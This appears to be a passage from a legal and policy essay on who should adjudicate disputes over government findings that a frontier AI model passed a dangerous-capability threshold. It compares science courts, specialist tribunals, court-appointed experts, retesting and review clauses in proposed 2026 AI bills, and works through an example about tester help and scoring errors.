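In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" (Jurs 2010, *Science Court*). Governments often had to act before scientists agreed, and Kantrowitz thought the members of advisory committees had often made up their minds beforehand. He wanted to separate the scientific questions from the political and moral ones, separate judges from advocates, and publish the results. In 1975, he added cross-examination and a standing group of scientific judges to the proposal.

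A White House task force under Kantrowitz worked out the details of a science court in 1976. The court would list the uncontested claims, give its findings on the contested ones, and say where it had no basis for a finding. *Proposed Science Court*, a 1977 law review article, explains that any conclusion would stand only until new evidence arose. The option to make no finding and the provisional conclusions would suit AI, because test results are often inconclusive and soon out of date.

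Twenty-eight scientific organisations supported testing a science court, and both presidential candidates endorsed the principle in 1976, but the Carter administration dropped the idea. Minnesota's governor suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line, but the utilities and their opponents never agreed to one. Kantrowitz said the mere threat of a science court had led professional societies to change their advice on routine breast X-rays for women under 50.

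Critics doubted that anyone could separate facts from values, since choosing which questions matter is itself political. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk makes a similar objection in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), and calls Kantrowitz's version of the science court fairly elitist. The objection is weaker where Congress has already set a threshold. Whether a model completed task 14 is a question of fact, and Congress made the political choice when it wrote "at least half". The objection is stronger for elicitation, because how hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends partly on how much risk society will accept.

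Another critic, Richard Talbott, pointed out that anyone who understood a dispute well enough to judge it would probably already have a firm opinion on it. Kantrowitz's answer was to pick judges from neighbouring disciplines. That could work for AI. The dispute in the running example is largely about sampling, scoring and outside help, which a statistician or someone who designs professional exams could judge without having worked for an AI company.

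Jurs wants Congress to create a "Court of Scientific Jurisdiction" whose judges would have life tenure under Article III of the Constitution. An earlier proposal, from 1981, relied on *Atlas Roofing* to let expert tribunals replace juries, but relying on that case has been riskier since *Jarkesy*.

### Four existing bodies

| Body | Who decides | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Circuit (US patents) | Life-tenured judges, who need no technical training | Supreme Court |
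| Licensing boards of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Usually a lawyer and two technical members | The Commission, then a court of appeals |
| UK Competition Appeal Tribunal | A legal chair and two members, often economists or business experts | Court of Appeal, mainly on points of law |
| US surveillance court | Sitting district judges, part-time | A three-judge court of review, then the Supreme Court |

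The Federal Circuit has heard nearly all American patent appeals since 1982. Congress created it partly because the regional courts disagreed so much about patents that companies competed to sue in a favourable one. It also hears cases on customs, government contracts and veterans' benefits.

The nuclear licensing boards are the closest model for judging a dangerous technology. One board had to decide whether the chance of an F-16 fighter crashing into a proposed store for spent nuclear fuel in Utah exceeded one in a million per year. In 2003 the board put the chance at about four in a million and ruled against the company applying for the licence. The company replied that most crashes would not break open a storage cask, and in 2005 the board accepted this by 2 votes to 1. The Commission authorised the licence that September, eight years after the application. The board's technical members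 could analyse a numerical threshold in detail, but their expertise did not make the case quick or the decision unanimous.

The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal can decide some appeals afresh, but in merger cases it only checks whether the regulator acted lawfully and rationally. It took less than seven months to review an order that Meta sell Giphy, a library of animated images. In June 2022 it upheld almost all of the regulator's reasoning but sent the case back because the regulator had withheld relevant information from Meta. Deciding afresh can take much longer. In 2017 the drug companies Pfizer and Flynn appealed against fines for overcharging. The tribunal set aside the finding of abuse in 2018, and the regulator made a new decision. In 2024 the tribunal found fault with the new decision too, replaced it with its own and imposed fines.

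The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, created in 1978, approves secret surveillance and usually hears only the government. Since 2015 it has had a panel of outside lawyers and experts with security clearances, called amici, whom it normally consults on new or significant legal questions. An amicus can be a specialist in communications technology, and a judge reading classified AI test logs would need roughly that kind of technical help.

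### Are specialists better judges?

The best data come from patent law. Henry and Turner (2006), in *The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's Impact on Patent Litigation*, compared decisions from before and after the court opened in 1982. Afterwards, patent owners were roughly three times as likely to win an appeal against a ruling that their patent was invalid, and trial courts were about half as likely to make such a ruling. The court may have come to favour patents because it saw so many of them, or it may have corrected its predecessors' hostility to them. Nobody has an independent measure of which patents deserved to survive, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

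Reversal rates have the same weakness. Kimberly Moore's *Are District Court Judges Equipped to Resolve Patent Cases?* (2001) found that the Federal Circuit rejected trial judges' interpretations of the words that define an invention in about a third of the cases appealed. Interpreting those words is much like interpreting "material human assistance". Schwartz (2009), in *Courting Specialization*, compared trial judges with the administrative judges of the International Trade Commission, who hear little except patent cases. He found no evidence that the Federal Circuit corrected the specialists less often. Experience may therefore help less than expected, at least on the meaning of words.

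The surveillance court approved about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012 and rejected about a dozen. Those figures make it look more compliant than it was, because the court also gets applications changed before it rules. Its presiding judge reported that about 24% of applications over three months in 2013 were substantively changed or withdrawn. But the judges' familiarity with the subject did not make up for the lack of an opposing party who could check the facts, and they missed serious problems. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser.

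A specialist court can also lose public trust. Congress created a Commerce Court in 1910 to review railway regulation and abolished it three years later, after the impeachment of one of its five judges and complaints that the court favoured the railways.

### Does AI need its own tribunal?

Supporters of a specialist tribunal would point first to its technical skill. An expert panel might notice at once that a tester's message about a corrupted file had solved the hardest step of a task. It could also apply one reading of the statute to every developer. Secrecy is another reason. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the President's order on voluntary model reviews told agencies to develop a classified process for testing frontier models. Federal judges do not need a clearance to read classified evidence, but the experts who assist them need one, and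 a standing tribunal could have cleared experts ready.

How much a tribunal's expertise would matter depends on the standard of review. At the National Academies workshop, George Gray, a former EPA science adviser, asked how far judicial review should go into technical risk assessment, because the numbers such assessments produce are what matter. Expertise is essential if a tribunal can decide the facts afresh, but if it may only ask whether an agency gave a rational explanation, expertise will mostly help it spot an irrational one sooner.

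The main argument against a new court is that it would hear very few cases, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. A court with three cases a year would gain little experience. Its judges' knowledge would also go out of date, which is a particular problem if they have life tenure. Experts inside an agency would not need life tenure, but the President could remove the official who reviews their decisions.

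Independence would be hard to secure in either case, since many of the people who know most about testing frontier models have worked for the developers or hope to. Specialists can also develop habits that suit their field but depart from general law. The Federal Circuit granted injunctions almost automatically to patent owners who won their cases, until the Supreme Court unanimously required it to apply the ordinary four-factor test in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). A tribunal that heard only cases about AI danger might treat every halt as justified, and one staffed from the industry might tend to find halts unjustified.

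With so few cases, assigning sitting judges makes more sense than appointing new ones. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court uses sitting judges, as did the Emergency Court of Appeals, which reviewed wartime price limits at the time of *Yakus v. United States* (1944). A small group of judges could hear AI cases when they arose and spend the rest of their time on ordinary work.

### Help for an ordinary judge

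Under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can appoint an expert witness whom neither side chose. In a 1993 survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, only about 20% of 431 trial judges had ever done so. Those who had appointed an expert nearly always reached a result consistent with the expert's advice, so a judge who appoints one AI scientist may in effect let that person decide the case. A panel reduces this danger but takes time. In 1996 a federal judge appointed four scientists to assess the risks of silicone breast implants, and they took about two years to report.

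A technical adviser explains concepts to the judge in private and does not normally testify. Judge Leventhal suggested scientific aides for appeals courts two years before he defended judges' ability to learn science in *Ethyl*. The parties cannot cross-examine an adviser, so they should at least see the judge's questions and the adviser's written answers. In an APA case, neither an adviser nor an appointed expert could ordinarily supply evidence that the agency lacked, but either could show the judge where the testers' hints appear in the logs.

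A retest before anyone sues would deal with the facts more directly. A laboratory that neither side controls could repeat the agency's test within a few weeks and add the results to the record. This would show whether the agency had used the wrong version of a model or reported a score that others could not reproduce.

A retest could not settle a close case, however. With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, a test would need about 160 tasks for the 95% interval around a score of 56% to exclude 50%. Confirming that each task takes a week would take a skilled person about three years. The laboratory would also have to choose between the agency's prompts and the developer's. Someone must therefore decide what "can complete" means before the retest starts, or the two sides will dispute the laboratory's score too.

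### The review clauses in proposed laws

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed procedure. A developer has 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary may delegate the hearing to any officer, but must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied". That clause has no exception for classified evidence, so a developer could receive much more information than the courts required the government to disclose in the terrorist-list cases.

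Access to court is much narrower. No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The district court in Washington must then set a schedule within ten days of the filing, and the developer has 30 days to appeal its judgment. The judge may stay or set aside a final order only after finding it arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, so a stay would be much harder to get than under the usual test. The developer also could not dispute the order's validity in a later penalty case, where fines could reach $10 million a day.

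The bill provides for expert panels, but they would advise on licensing the private organisations that assess developers' safeguards. An official could order a fresh assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but the developer would have no right to demand one.

These clauses may change before any vote. In November Representative Trahan outlined revisions that would let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). State laws more protective than the bill would also survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). State courts might then hear disputes over the same model, which would weaken the argument that a single federal court would provide consistency. Democrats won both houses of Congress in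 November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the form of future AI legislation as still unclear.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a dangerous incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying the order (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). In a challenge to such an order, the parties would dispute what happened in the incident more than a test score.

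*Model Legislation* (2024), a draft act from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, centers on permits and emergency powers. Under the 2025 version, a developer would need independent auditors to certify its safeguards before a new federal office issued a deployment permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025). A developer that brought a challenge would usually be contesting a refused permit, and would probably have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Unlike the APA, the 2025 version also provides compensation for innocent parties after an emergency intervention.

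### The running example in two designs

Suppose Congress applied the FRONTIER Act bill's procedure to the running example. The developer receives a provisional order on day 0, requests a hearing on day 10 and obtains all 200 logs. Its engineers find the testers' messages in 30 successful runs and the faulty scoring of eight tasks. The Secretary rejects both objections by day 40 and issues a final order by day 45. The developer can sue on ordinary grounds only after the final order, which lapses on day 135 unless the Secretary renews it. The developer has a good chance of winning if the Secretary ignored the eight tasks, but will probably lose if the Secretary gave a plausible answer, even one a specialist would think wrong.

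Suppose the case goes to a board like the nuclear ones, with the power to decide the facts afresh. Its members are a lawyer, a statistician and a designer of professional exams. The lawyer rules that help is material if it supplied a step the model had failed to complete. The other two read the 30 logs and find material help in nine runs, which leaves 103 successes in 200, or 51.5%. They then discard three of the eight disputed tasks. Those three account for 15 runs and 14 of the remaining successes, so the score falls to 89 of 185, or 48%, and the board cancels the finding.

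The board has examined the evidence far more carefully than a judge would have, but it has cancelled the finding because of a two-point shortfall in a test with a margin of error of more than ten points. If it had kept two of the three tasks it discarded, the score would have been just above 50%. A statute that creates such a board should therefore include a rule for results this close to the threshold. The rule could keep the halt in place for a few weeks while an independent laboratory tests the model on new tasks, and then lift it unless the new score is clearly above the threshold.
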